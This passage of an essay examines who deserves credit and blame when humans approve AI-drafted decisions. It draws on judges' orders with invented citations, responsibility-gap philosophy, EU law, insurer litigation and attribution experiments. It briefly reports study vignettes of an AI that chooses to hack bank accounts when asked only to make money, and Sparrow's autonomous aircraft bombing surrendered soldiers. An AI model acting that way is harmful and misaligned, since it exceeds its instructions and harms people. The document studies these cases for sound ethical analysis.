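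None of the three excuses helps the judges much. They had complete control over what went out in their names. Wingate mentions "a very busy docket", but he doesn't claim that it prevented anyone from reviewing the order. Neals comes closest to an excuse when he calls the episode "unforeseeable", because the intern broke his policy and told nobody. But he could have known that an unreviewed draft shouldn't be published without knowing about ChatGPT. The same review would have caught anything an intern made up. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) reports that it had been alerting courts since 2024 to the risks AI posed for judicial opinions. So Neals has a fair excuse for not knowing how the errors got into the draft, but that does little to excuse him for releasing it.

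The intern deserves some blame for breaking Neals's rule, though perhaps less if nobody had explained it clearly. Neals had only given it to his staff verbally. His written ban fixes that but still depends on interns obeying it. Bloomberg Government reports that Judge Xavier Rodriguez in Texas instead encourages his staff to use AI, as long as he approves each tool and they check everything it produces in a legal database. Like Wingate's printed cases, the database check can catch a fabricated citation even if someone has used AI in secret.

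Wingate's handling of the correction adds to his blame. Two days after the order appeared, Mississippi's lawyers pointed out the errors, and the court replaced the order with a corrected version. According to Robinson, that version still cited a case that does not exist, and a news site questioned the citation that same month. Wingate could have said before the lawyers complained that he didn't know the draft was unreliable, but he knew by the time the corrected version was issued, and a clerk could have checked every citation in it in a few hours at most.

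In October 2026, a federal appeals court cancelled a later injunction Wingate issued in the case and gave the case to another judge. In the passages Arrington quotes, the appeals court wrote that Wingate had "carelessly exercised" his power and called the proceedings "a botch job". It also objected that Wingate's court had backdated the corrected order and replaced the original without explanation, although Wingate had written that his staff kept the record transparent. Hiding a mistake is a separate fault from making it, and AI played no part in the hiding.

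The appeals court imposed no penalty on Wingate, although lawyers who file invented cases can face fines. It also thought he had misread Supreme Court decisions, so it isn't clear that he would have lost because of the fabrications alone. One of its three judges joined only the final paragraph of the opinion, which contained the court's order.

If these cases have a moral crumple zone, it is probably the intern and the clerk. They were closest to the software and easiest to blame, and both judges wrote that they had taken "appropriate action" over the staff members' conduct. FedScoop's *Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say* reports a Perplexity spokesperson's statement that the company advises all users to check its tool's work. The appeals court nevertheless blamed Judge Wingate. That seems right, because he had authority over both the clerk and the review,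 and because he accepted the role when he wrote in his letter that it was his job to ensure the veracity of every case his orders cite.

### What court guidance now requires

The Administrative Office issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025, eleven days after Wingate's order. The office advises judges and staff to verify everything an AI tool produces and warns them against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases. It also reminds people who use AI or approve its use that they are accountable for the resulting work. This establishes who is accountable for a bad order, but not how to divide the blame between a judge who didn't check it and an intern who didn't admit to using ChatGPT.

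Since then, the rules have remained patchy. Rodriguez explains in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy. New York's state courts have a single policy restricting all judges and staff to approved tools, according to Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff*. But Thomsen's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* reports a survey in which nearly a quarter of federal judges had no official AI policy, and 61.1% said that nobody had offered them training or that they didn't know whether anyone had.

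Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommended that institutions train the people who use language models. If a court hasn't provided that training, an intern who didn't know that these models can invent cases has a partial excuse. A judge has less of an excuse, because judges had a duty to check their clerks' citations long before AI, and looking up a case doesn't require knowing how a language model works.

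## Deciding what falls to the AI system and the organisations behind it

The warehouse worker lost his benefit because the AI system failed to load his doctor's letter, and the officer isn't to blame for that failure. Blaming the AI system makes sense only if an AI system can deserve blame.

### Whether an AI system can deserve credit or blame

The system helped to cause the refusal, but something can cause harm without being to blame for it, as frost does when it bursts a pipe. Most philosophers think that only a *moral agent* can deserve credit or blame. A moral agent is, roughly, someone who can recognise moral reasons, act on them, and fairly face the consequences of ignoring them. The usual view is that today's AI systems are not moral agents. A drafting system can write about a claimant's hardship, but on this view nothing matters to it, so it can't act out of concern for him or regret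 having failed him.

Companies are a problem for this view because they have no feelings of their own, yet courts convict them of crimes and people blame them without any obvious confusion. Philip Pettit (2007), in *Responsibility Incorporated*, argued that we can fairly hold a group responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options on the evidence, and can act on its judgement. These conditions don't include consciousness, and Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI systems could in principle meet similar ones.

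A modern drafting system seems to come fairly close. It proposes granting or refusing a claim, weighs the evidence in the file, and rewrites the draft if the officer points out a mistake. Someone who says it only imitates judgement has to explain why a company's judgement, which consists of votes and memos, is more real.

The best reply is that a company can answer for a mistake in ways a drafting system can't. If a court fines a company, its owners lose money and its managers have a reason to run it differently. The company can also compensate the victim and promise to do better. A drafting system has no money to lose and no say in how its developer retrains it. Engineers can correct it, but that isn't blame, any more than correcting a thermostat is. The reply depends on how people build and use these systems now, so it doesn't prove that no AI could ever be a moral agent.

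Even if the system were a moral agent, the agency couldn't use it as an excuse. Like an employer whose clerk had been careless, the agency would still have to explain how it chose the system and who checked the work. As with Douglas's robbers, blaming the system wouldn't use up the blame that people deserve. An investigator can therefore divide the blame among the people and organisations without first settling whether the system is a moral agent.

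### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines would cause some harms for which nobody could be blamed. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. But a machine that changes its own rules as it learns can behave in ways that neither could have predicted, and Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame them for that behaviour.

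The best-known example of the problem comes from Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), in which an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets. The commanding officer sent it out but didn't choose this target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to send such weapons to war.

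Someone could make a similar argument about the warehouse worker:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had some control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. The officer couldn't have foreseen that the letter was missing.
3. The developer's engineers and the agency's managers couldn't have foreseen it either.
4. The system can't deserve blame.
5. So nobody deserves blame for the nine weeks.

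The third step is the weak one, because the engineers and managers could have known that letters would sometimes fail to load, even if they couldn't have known that this one would. Nevada's agency found a similar fault when it tested its tool. A brewery that knows one bottle in 20 is cracked can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which customer would cut his hand. A developer can also avoid Matthias's original problem by leaving a system unchanged while it is in use and testing each new version on old claims before releasing it.

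Daniel Tigard attacks the idea of a gap more directly in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that can extend to new technologies. On his view, we already respond to wrongdoing when we demand explanations for what a machine did, restrict its use or change how it works. Tigard is right that an office has plenty of useful responses to a bad draft, but someone who believes in the gap could accept all of them and still say that nobody deserves blame.

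Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps*, asks exactly when such gaps occur and why they would matter if they did. Suppose the developer had tested the system on every common type of attachment, the agency had audited it, and the letter failed to load because of a fault that no reasonable test would have found. The third step would then be true, and nobody would deserve blame. But the worker could still get his money and an explanation, which the agency can owe him without having done anything wrong, and the developer could still repair the fault. The worker would have no culprit, but people often have none after accidents that don't involve AI either.

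Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think the debate has concentrated too much on blame. They separate a gap in blame from two gaps in accountability, where nobody can explain a decision to the people it affects or to the public. The fourth gap is in *active responsibility*, where the people around a system don't know what they should do to prevent harm. They propose designing the whole arrangement so that it responds to the relevant human reasons, and so that at least one person involved understands both the system and her own responsibility for it. This would help when a manager assumes that the developer tested the attachments and the developer assumes that the agency did, which is a more common problem in an office than a freak accident. There would still be nobody to blame for a freak accident.

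Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace some of the disagreement to an older dispute over whether being responsible comes before the practice of holding people responsible, or after it. If being responsible comes first, there may be harms for which nobody is to blame, whereas if the practice comes first, people can adapt it to new cases, much as Tigard suggests. In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda argues that the problem becomes one of two familiar ones, depending on how we think of AI agency. Either many people each contributed a little to the harm, or a group acted and is responsible as a group. A benefits office looks much more like the first case.

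### Too many responsible parties

In *AI and Responsibility* (2025), Maximilian Kiener argues that AI leads to *responsibility abundance* rather than a responsibility gap. In his view, many parties are responsible for the same harm, and the difficulty is dealing with them all.

This describes the warehouse case better. If an engineer had added a warning for documents that fail to load, the officer would have asked for the letter. If a manager had tested the system with attachments, the agency would have found the fault. Either change alone would have prevented the harm, so the engineer and the manager each have a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. Each can also truthfully say that the other could have prevented it. The worker may then spend months going from one to the other, which is hardly better for him than if no one were responsible.

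The worker needs one party that has to answer to him first. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener considers whether someone could take responsibility simply by saying so, much as a patient makes an operation permissible by consenting to it. He rejects the idea that a military commander could make herself liable in advance to blame and punishment for whatever an autonomous weapon does. But he thinks people can make themselves *answerable* for harm, even after it has happened. An agency could do this by promising in every decision letter to explain and correct mistakes, whoever caused them. The worker could then take his complaint to the agency, which could argue with its developer later. The officer's signature can serve a similar purpose by identifying who will explain the refusal.

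### Where the reviewer's lost credit goes

Sandel thought our admiration for an athlete on steroids moves to his pharmacist. Similarly, the credit the officer loses by approving a draft instead of writing the decision might move to the system's developer.

The developer deserves credit for building a system that gets 95% of claims right, but not for each correct decision. An officer who decides 1,000 claims alone and gets 900 right can take credit for those 900 decisions. If reviewer B signs 1,000 drafts unread, 950 decisions are right, but B deserves credit for none of them. That credit doesn't pass to the engineers, who have never heard of the hotel porter or the school cleaner, just as the inventor of a lock doesn't get credit for each burglary it prevents. Nor do the engineers deserve more credit for the system because B stopped reading the drafts.

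The agency can deserve credit too, if it compared several systems, tested the one it chose and left its officers enough time to check. An agency that bought the cheapest system and was lucky deserves very little credit, even if its decisions are just as accurate.

People whose writing was used to train the system have a different kind of claim. Suppose the system was trained partly on thousands of old appeal rulings. The referees who wrote them contributed to its skill unintentionally, and removing any one ruling would make almost no difference. Perhaps someone owes them thanks or payment, but it would be strange to praise them for a decision about a porter they never met. Their claim would be much stronger if the developer had built the system mainly from the rulings of a dozen referees in one office, because it would then depend on the skill of a few identifiable people.

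For many routine approvals, some of the credit the officer loses seems to go to nobody. This is less troubling than blame that goes to nobody, because no one has to make up for a success. The claimant has received the right decision, and it's hard to see who would complain.

The AI system's drafts are right 95% of the time, and after reviewer A checks them, 97% of the decisions are right. If the developer advertises its system as 97% accurate, it takes credit for A's work. The agency can prevent this by publishing both figures.

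### Why a chatbot can't be an author

Medical journals have had to decide who gets credit for a text, and they tie credit to accountability. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes recommendations on authorship for them. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* gives four conditions, and an author has to meet all of them:

- She contributed substantially to the design of the research, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting the data.
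- She drafted the paper or reviewed it critically.
- She approved the final version.
- She agreed to be accountable for the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates any doubts about it.

An AI system can analyse data and draft a paper, so it could plausibly meet the first two ICMJE criteria for authorship. But ICMJE rules out chatbots as authors, on the ground that a chatbot can't answer for whether a paper is accurate, honest and original. It asks authors who used AI to help with the writing to disclose this in the acknowledgements, where journals also list people who only helped with the writing.

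These conditions apply well to Ruth and Colin. Ruth meets them all because she interpreted the evidence in the porter's file, reviewed the draft critically, approved it and is accountable for it. If Colin signed without reading, he approved the decision and is accountable for it, but he fails the first two conditions. Accountability is necessary but not sufficient for credit under these rules, so Colin would have to answer for the decision without getting an author's credit, as the credit-blame asymmetry predicts.

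Journals' rule that an author must be able to answer for the work is too strict as a general theory of credit. A composer who died two centuries ago can't answer for her symphony, but we still credit her with it. Journals require accountability for the practical reason that an editor who receives a complaint about a paper needs somebody to investigate it. That is a good reason to keep a chatbot's name off the list of authors, but it doesn't settle how much of the paper the chatbot produced.

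ICMJE (2026) announced a new section on AI. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* applies its principles to peer reviewers and editors as well as authors. They remain responsible for the accuracy of anything they produce with AI, and they should disclose which tool they used and why.

### What European law asks of developers and agencies

The EU's AI Act divides most duties between the *provider*, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it at work. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes public authorities' use of AI to assess who qualifies for benefits, so if the officer worked in an EU country, the strictest rules would cover her drafts.

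Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The design must let them override the system, understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A developer whose software showed officers only the draft, with no way to open the claim file, would struggle to meet this requirement, however well the officers were trained.

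Under Article 26, the agency, as the deployer, must choose competent people with enough authority to oversee the system and give them the support they need. It must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses the system to help decide about them. It must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. This could matter to the warehouse worker, because losing a letter in the agency's own scanner would be a different failure from losing it in the developer's software. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a public authority that finds a high-risk system missing from the EU's database must not use it.

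One organisation can have the duties of both a provider and a deployer. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended text of the Act, refers to rules on when a deployer becomes the provider. An agency that uses a general chatbot to draft benefit decisions may become the provider of a high-risk system. If it does, it can't leave questions about the design to the chatbot's developer.

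These duties fall on the organisations that design the officer's tools and working day. Neither article places them on her personally. But an agency could formally meet them and still give her nine minutes a file. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that human oversight can preserve accountability in name while the design of the work makes it impossible to exercise in practice. He recommends checking whether the task leaves time for real scrutiny, and testing whether reviewers can still detect failures after long use of a system.

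No benefits office has to comply with these high-risk rules yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those that affect access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts that need such a decision, and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Decisions fall outside the article if an officer really reviews each draft, but may still fall under it if the officer signs everything, because European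 data protection authorities have said in their guidelines that a token human gesture doesn't count.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the GDPR's article on automated decisions to organisations that prepare a decision for somebody else. SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to pay their debts, had given a lender negative information about a woman, and the lender refused her credit. She asked SCHUFA to explain her score. It described in general terms how it calculated scores but kept the details secret, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. Otherwise the woman would have had no protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to.

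A draft settles more than a credit score does, since it proposes an answer and gives reasons. If officers approve nearly every draft, a claimant could argue that the draft is the real decision. But the approval rate can't prove this alone. Reviewer A approves 96% of drafts, mainly because most of them are right, and Reviewer B approves 100%. A court would learn more from a log of which files each reviewer opened. It would also have to ask whose decision the draft was. SCHUFA calculated scores for its own business, but if a developer runs a system on an agency's instructions, the agency may be the one that has to answer for the draft.

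### Who denied the care

A similar question arises in American litigation against a health insurer. Potter (2026) describes the lead case in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients claim that the insurer replaced doctors' judgement with nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care.

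nH Predict predicts a length of stay and doesn't draft a decision with reasons, so the case isn't quite about AI drafts. But the claims that remain ask who really decided. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March, the insurer's documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The court dismissed several other claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but it let the patients argue that the insurer broke this promise. If it did, it broke the contract even in cases where the prediction was medically right.

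UnitedHealth Group says that doctors made the decisions. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that about 2,000 care coordinators can approve care but can't deny it, and that they refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who decide without relying on the nH Predict program. But it also says that coordinators use the program to help schedule their reviews of a patient's care. A doctor could therefore judge every case independently and still see some of them sooner because of the program.

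Potter, a critic of the industry, writes that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the program predicted, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, staff had little freedom to disagree with the program. Potter also explains that the widely quoted "90% error rate" comes from the complaint and counts only the denials that patients appealed. According to the complaint, patients appealed about 0.2% of denials, so out of every 1,000, about two would be appealed and 998 would not be re-examined. The high success rate of appeals is a reason to audit the other denials, but it doesn't show how many of them were wrong.

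The March order gives the patients a way to find out who decided. The court told the insurer to hand over documents on whether it had designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, how it paid and evaluated the staff who made recommendations, and what its AI review board did. The insurer didn't have to hand over the source code. An investigator would want much the same documents from a benefits agency.

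No court had decided by September 2026 whether the program replaced the doctors. UnitedHealth Group denies liability in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed that month, and notes that the court hasn't certified the case as a class action. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification and expected the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027. Those dates may slip, because in its *Minute Entry* (2026) for 1 September the court extended a deadline for expert evidence and asked both sides to propose new dates for the rest.

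UnitedHealth Group owns the company that makes nH Predict, so the patients could sue the developer and the user together. When the two are separate, people may sue the developer directly. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that the software company Workday must face claims that its AI unlawfully screened out applicants for jobs at other companies. The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't establish that Workday did anything wrong.

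### Who answers for the warehouse worker's refusal

Suppose an investigator confirms that the developer's software, not the agency's scanner, lost the doctor's letter. The officer, her agency and the developer each bear some responsibility, but whether any of them deserves blame depends on what they knew or should have found out. The table sets out their moral responsibilities. A country's laws might divide legal responsibility differently.

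| Party | What it answers for | Ground | When it deserves blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer (the officer) | Reading the file, and explaining why she approved the refusal | She could reject the draft, and checking it was her job | If the file hinted at a missing letter and she ignored the hint |
| Deploying organisation (the agency) | The refusal itself, the unpaid benefit, the choice of system and the time allowed for checking | It has the power to decide claims, and it chose the system and set the workload | If it knew that letters went missing, or would have known after reasonable testing |
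| Developer | The loading fault, the lack of a warning, and the repair | It designed the software and is best placed to find out how it fails | If it knew about the fault and kept quiet, or skipped tests that would have revealed it |

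## How observers divide credit and blame, and where they err

An investigator filling in a table like the one above will have hunches as well as arguments. Psychologists and economists have measured many of the hunches people have about work done with AI. Anyone dividing credit and blame should know about these hunches because they probably share them, and because reviewers respond to the credit they get, even if they deserve more or less.

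In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), paid workers relied less on AI when a manager would see how much they had used it, because they expected the manager to mark them down. Some of these workers later acted as managers. Each ranked 20 other workers, whose profiles showed how accurate they had been and how much AI they had used, and could earn money by predicting who would do well in a second job. They marked down the heavy users of AI too, even though they knew what it was like to face the same judgement.

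Experiments like this show how people judge others, and those judgements may be unfair. Even if nine out of ten managers would pay the benefits officer less for using AI, she might still deserve the same pay. But an experiment can expose a mistake if people judge someone differently because of a detail that makes no difference to what that person did, knew or could have done. Hardly any experiments so far involve approving a draft. The closest is about a blogger who skims an AI's text and publishes it.

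### Lower pay for using AI

The evidence on pay is the most extensive. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies in which 4,956 participants consistently set lower pay for workers who used AI than for workers who didn't. The gap appeared across different kinds of work and forms of payment, regardless of what participants thought of the quality of the result.

An earlier version of *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) included two studies in which real gig workers lost money for using AI. In one, the worker who had used AI got 35 cents of a $1 pool, and the worker who had not used it got 65 cents. In the other, participants could pay up to $5. They paid $2.28 for work done with AI, about 30% less than the $3.27 they paid for work done without it. The workers were not approving drafts in either study.

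The earlier version attributes part of the gap to a belief that people who use AI deserve less credit. The later version attributes it to perceived effort and perceived agency, meaning how far the worker was seen as the source of the main idea or creative work. When workers kept the core creative tasks for themselves, they recovered most of the lost pay.

Effort can't be the whole explanation. In one of the earlier studies, help from another person raised a worker's pay while help from AI lowered it, though both presumably save the worker some effort. Perhaps participants thought that working with a colleague also takes effort, or that finding a good helper is a skill.

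The benefits officer would struggle to avoid this cut in pay, because she can't keep the core task for herself. Every draft reaches her with its conclusion already written. However thoroughly she checks a draft, the decision didn't originate with her, so someone who values only originality will overlook most of her work.

A pay cut might be fair if the worker really did less. But a manager who knows only that an officer used AI has to guess how much she did, and would cut Ruth's pay as much as Colin's. That guess might be defensible if the manager had no other evidence, but a manager with a log of which files each officer opened doesn't need to guess.

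*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants could spend their own money to destroy part of what other people had earned in a task. Some of these people had used a language model, and participants did pay to punish them. The disapproval people express in surveys can therefore carry over into action, though the targets had used AI to do the task and weren't reviewing its decisions.

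### What colleagues infer about the person

People may also think less of a worker who uses AI. Jessica Reif, a researcher at Duke University, told PsyPost in *People who use AI may pay a social price* that employees had described hesitating to use AI because of the social consequences, not because its output was poor. She and her colleagues ran four experiments with more than 4,400 participants, who judged AI users to be less competent and less motivated. The participants were judging a person and had no draft to assess.

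The finding that AI use makes people look less competent is less certain than the finding about pay. *Observer Perceptions of GenAI Use and Interpersonal Trust*, a 2026 paper, calls the evidence on competence mixed.

Even if the finding holds, it shouldn't affect how anyone judges the benefits officer, because she didn't choose to use AI.

### The same contribution from a colleague and an AI

People who imagine themselves as the author give the human more credit. For *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) surveyed 155 employees of a large technology company. Each imagined writing something at work with help from either a colleague or an AI, then divided the authorship for 18 kinds of contribution on a scale from –3 (the employee was the sole author) to +3 (the helper was). No money depended on the answers.

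The AI usually got less credit than a colleague for the same contribution, often by about half a point. A colleague who wrote an equal share of the text scored –0.16, and an AI that did the same scored –0.67. A colleague who wrote all of the text scored 2.70, which counts as sole authorship, and an AI that did so scored 2.05.

The scale divides authorship between two parties, so any credit the AI lost went to the employee. People therefore kept more credit for themselves when a machine did the writing than when a colleague did, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants paid *other* people less when a machine had helped them than when a person had. If both tendencies are common, an officer and her manager could disagree about her share of the credit before either has looked at what she did.

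Medical journals refuse to list an AI as an author because it can't answer for the work. That may be fair, but it doesn't mean the person contributed more. The credit might belong to nobody, an answer the scale didn't allow.

Two of the contributions resemble parts of the officer's situation. An AI that wrote the complete text without being asked scored 2.48, close to sole authorship. A helper who only checked the facts, whether a colleague (–1.72) or an AI (–1.95), earned an acknowledgement but not authorship. The officer receives a complete text she didn't ask for and then checks its facts, so by these standards she would earn only an acknowledgement for her own decision.

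That convention may suit a report or an article, whose readers want to know who had the ideas. But a claimant needs the decision to be correct. If the officer is the one who ensures this, her contribution matters more than the kind of acknowledgement a fact-checker gets would suggest.

### Skimming a text and publishing it

The experiment closest to approving an AI draft is in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), by Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues. They gave 1,802 people in four countries a story about Robin, who either writes a blog post by hand using information from the internet or gets a language model to write it, then skims the post and publishes it. The post turns out to be either useful to many people or full of harmful disinformation. Each participant read one version and rated the credit or blame Robin deserved from 0 to 100. The ratings had no effect on anyone's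 pay.

The table shows the change when Robin used a standard language model instead of writing by hand. It leaves out Singapore, where a programming error spoiled this comparison.

| Country | Change in credit | Change in blame |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | –18.5 | +11.4 |
| United States | –24.7 | +5.5 (could be chance) |
| China | –11.8 | –3.1 (could be chance) |

Participants everywhere therefore gave Robin less credit for using AI, and the researchers detected no reduction in blame. Some of the same researchers had argued for roughly this asymmetry as philosophers. The British participants even blamed Robin more for using AI.

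That extra blame could be a prejudice against AI, since Robin skims the post in every version. It could also be reasonable, because someone who writes a post by hand has at least read the sources before skimming the result, while someone who uses an AI's text has only skimmed it. On that view, the British participants noticed a real difference in care, and the Americans and Chinese gave it too little weight.

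In every country, participants gave Robin more blame for a harmful post than credit for a useful one, even when Robin wrote the post by hand, with no AI involved. Without the handwritten version for comparison, researchers could have mistaken this general readiness to blame for an effect of AI. Earp and colleagues collected the answers between July and September 2023, using a story that introduced ChatGPT as a new technology. People who use AI every day may judge Robin differently now.

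In a third version, the model had been trained on Robin's own earlier writing. Participants in Britain, America and Singapore gave Robin 14 to 18 points more credit for using this model than for using a standard one. In Britain, America and China, Robin's credit was not reliably lower than for writing by hand. One participant explained that the output came from "Robin's own work".

Suppose an agency trained its system on the benefits officer's old rulings. People might then give her nearly full credit for a draft she had only skimmed. She deserves some credit for the skill in those rulings, but she did that work years ago, and it shouldn't count as evidence that she checked today's claim.

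### Credit for a warning

An older experiment found that AI can attract credit much more easily than blame. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people to rate responsibility on a 200-point scale in stories about a driver whose car had an AI warning system. The working AI system's rating was 86 points higher when the driver avoided a crash than when the car crashed, while the driver's rating differed by only 3 points. The stories were imaginary, no money was at stake, and the driver was responding to a warning rather than approving a decision.

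Longin and colleagues call the difference an outcome bias, but part of it may be reasonable. A warning helps to prevent a crash if the driver heeds it, but doesn't cause one if the driver ignores it. The same would be true of software that highlights a suspicious wage slip for the benefits officer.

When there was no crash, participants rated the driver 43 points less responsible if the AI was on than if it was off. This loss of credit is harder to defend, because the driver still had to act on the warning. Likewise, an officer who investigates a highlighted wage slip deserves credit for investigating it, even though she had help finding it.

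After a crash, the working AI reduced the driver's rating by 28 points. In a smaller follow-up, a mechanical device reduced it by 17 points, which could have been chance. The contrast between the devices was clearer, as people held the AI partly responsible but not the mechanical device, even though they described both as tools.

### Where the machine's blame goes

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what people do with a machine's share of the blame when they learn that they can't blame it. In the study, 199 Americans acted as mock jurors. Each considered two of four accidents, such as one in which an AI deleted a company's data, and divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. Of the jurors who passed the attention checks, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case.

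The researchers then explained that an AI isn't a legal person and asked for a new division without it. Three jurors had started with the same percentages:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| First juror's revision | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second juror's revision | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Third juror's revision | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

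The first juror gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. The second kept the other three shares in roughly their original proportions. The third more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the deployer's, although nobody's conduct had changed.

Nguyen and colleagues call it *blame leakage* when the victim or the user takes on too much of the AI's share of the blame. This happened in 73% of the divisions that had blamed the AI, assuming the deployer should take the AI's entire share, and in 27% assuming everyone's share should grow in proportion. The damages were hypothetical, and participants were not reviewing drafts.

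Some leakage is hard to avoid because the percentages have to add up to 100. Moral blame has no fixed total, as the example of Douglas's robbers showed, so someone judging the victim morally should leave his blame unchanged. Under a strict rule in some American states, a victim who is even slightly at fault gets no compensation, so a juror who moves a few points onto a blameless victim could cost him the whole award.

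An investigator could make the same mistake about the warehouse worker. The investigator might first think that the computer lost the worker's letter. After hearing that a computer can't be at fault, the investigator might then wonder why the worker never rang to check that the letter had arrived, or why the officer didn't ring him. These may be good questions, but they were just as good before anyone ruled out blaming the computer.

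The jurors' explanations did little to show what had influenced them. In a last round, some of them learned about legal rules under which a small change in fault could cross a threshold and greatly change the damages. They rarely changed their division enough to cross it. Those who did gave a new argument about the facts and didn't mention the rule or the money.

### More parties, less blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told people in Britain and America about a human and an AI whose actions led to someone hacking bank accounts. In some stories the human ordered the hacking and the AI carried it out. In others the human only asked the AI to make money, and it chose hacking as the method. The researchers also swapped the roles, so that participants judged a human and an AI for the same act. Average blame, out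 of 100, was:

| What the human or AI did | Blame for a human | Blame for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Carried out the order | 87 | 47 |
| Only asked for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack to get the money | 94 | 74 |

People blamed the human more than the AI every time, by 20 to 40 points. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less autonomous. The gap may well be fair, since a human can refuse an order and understands what theft does to its victims. But 50 points of blame seems a lot for a human who had only asked for money and neither ordered nor expected the crime.

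Carro and Lagnado then added the company that developed the AI. People blamed the AI about as much as before but judged the human user less severely. The difference was clearest in the story where the AI had chosen to hack, even though the user in this version had, if anything, behaved worse by also leaving the system unsupervised.

Describing the AI in more detail had a similar effect. When the researchers described it as a language model that made the plan and a separate tool that carried it out, blame for a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done the same thing in both versions. An incident report that lists the document loader, language model and search software separately could make everyone in the benefits office look less at fault than one that lists only "the system".

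These were ratings of fictional stories with no money involved, and the human gave an instruction instead of approving a result. An earlier experiment, reported in *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), is closer to the officer's position. Participants thought the supervisor of a supervised AI was more responsible, and deserved more punishment, than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. They thought everyone else who might be liable was less responsible, and deserved less punishment, when the AI was supervised. Appointing a supervisor may therefore shift blame towards that person from the people who built or bought the system.

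Blaming the supervisor would be fair if she had the time and power to stop mistakes. If she had nine minutes per file and a manager who disliked rejections, she would be what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who is blamed for a failure she had little control over.

### Following advice and ignoring it

People can also punish someone for disagreeing with a recommendation. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, tested this with real money. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, worth £4, or keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, recommending one of the choices. Then 633 Americans could each spend up to 20 of their own points to punish a decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent. The researchers randomly selected one in ten evaluators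 and carried out one of their punishments.

The evaluators spent an average of 5.4 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice, a punishment that would cost the decision-maker about 65p. They spent 6.1 points if the decision-maker had ignored generous advice and 4.3 if he had followed selfish advice. Whether an AI or a person had written the advice made no detectable difference. After selfish advice, the evaluators spent an average of 4.33 points if it came from an AI and 4.35 if it came from a person.

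The evaluators rated decision-makers who followed an AI as slightly more responsible than those who followed a person, by about 2 points out of 100, but didn't punish them more. An investigator relying on surveys alone might expect a difference in treatment that wouldn't appear in practice.

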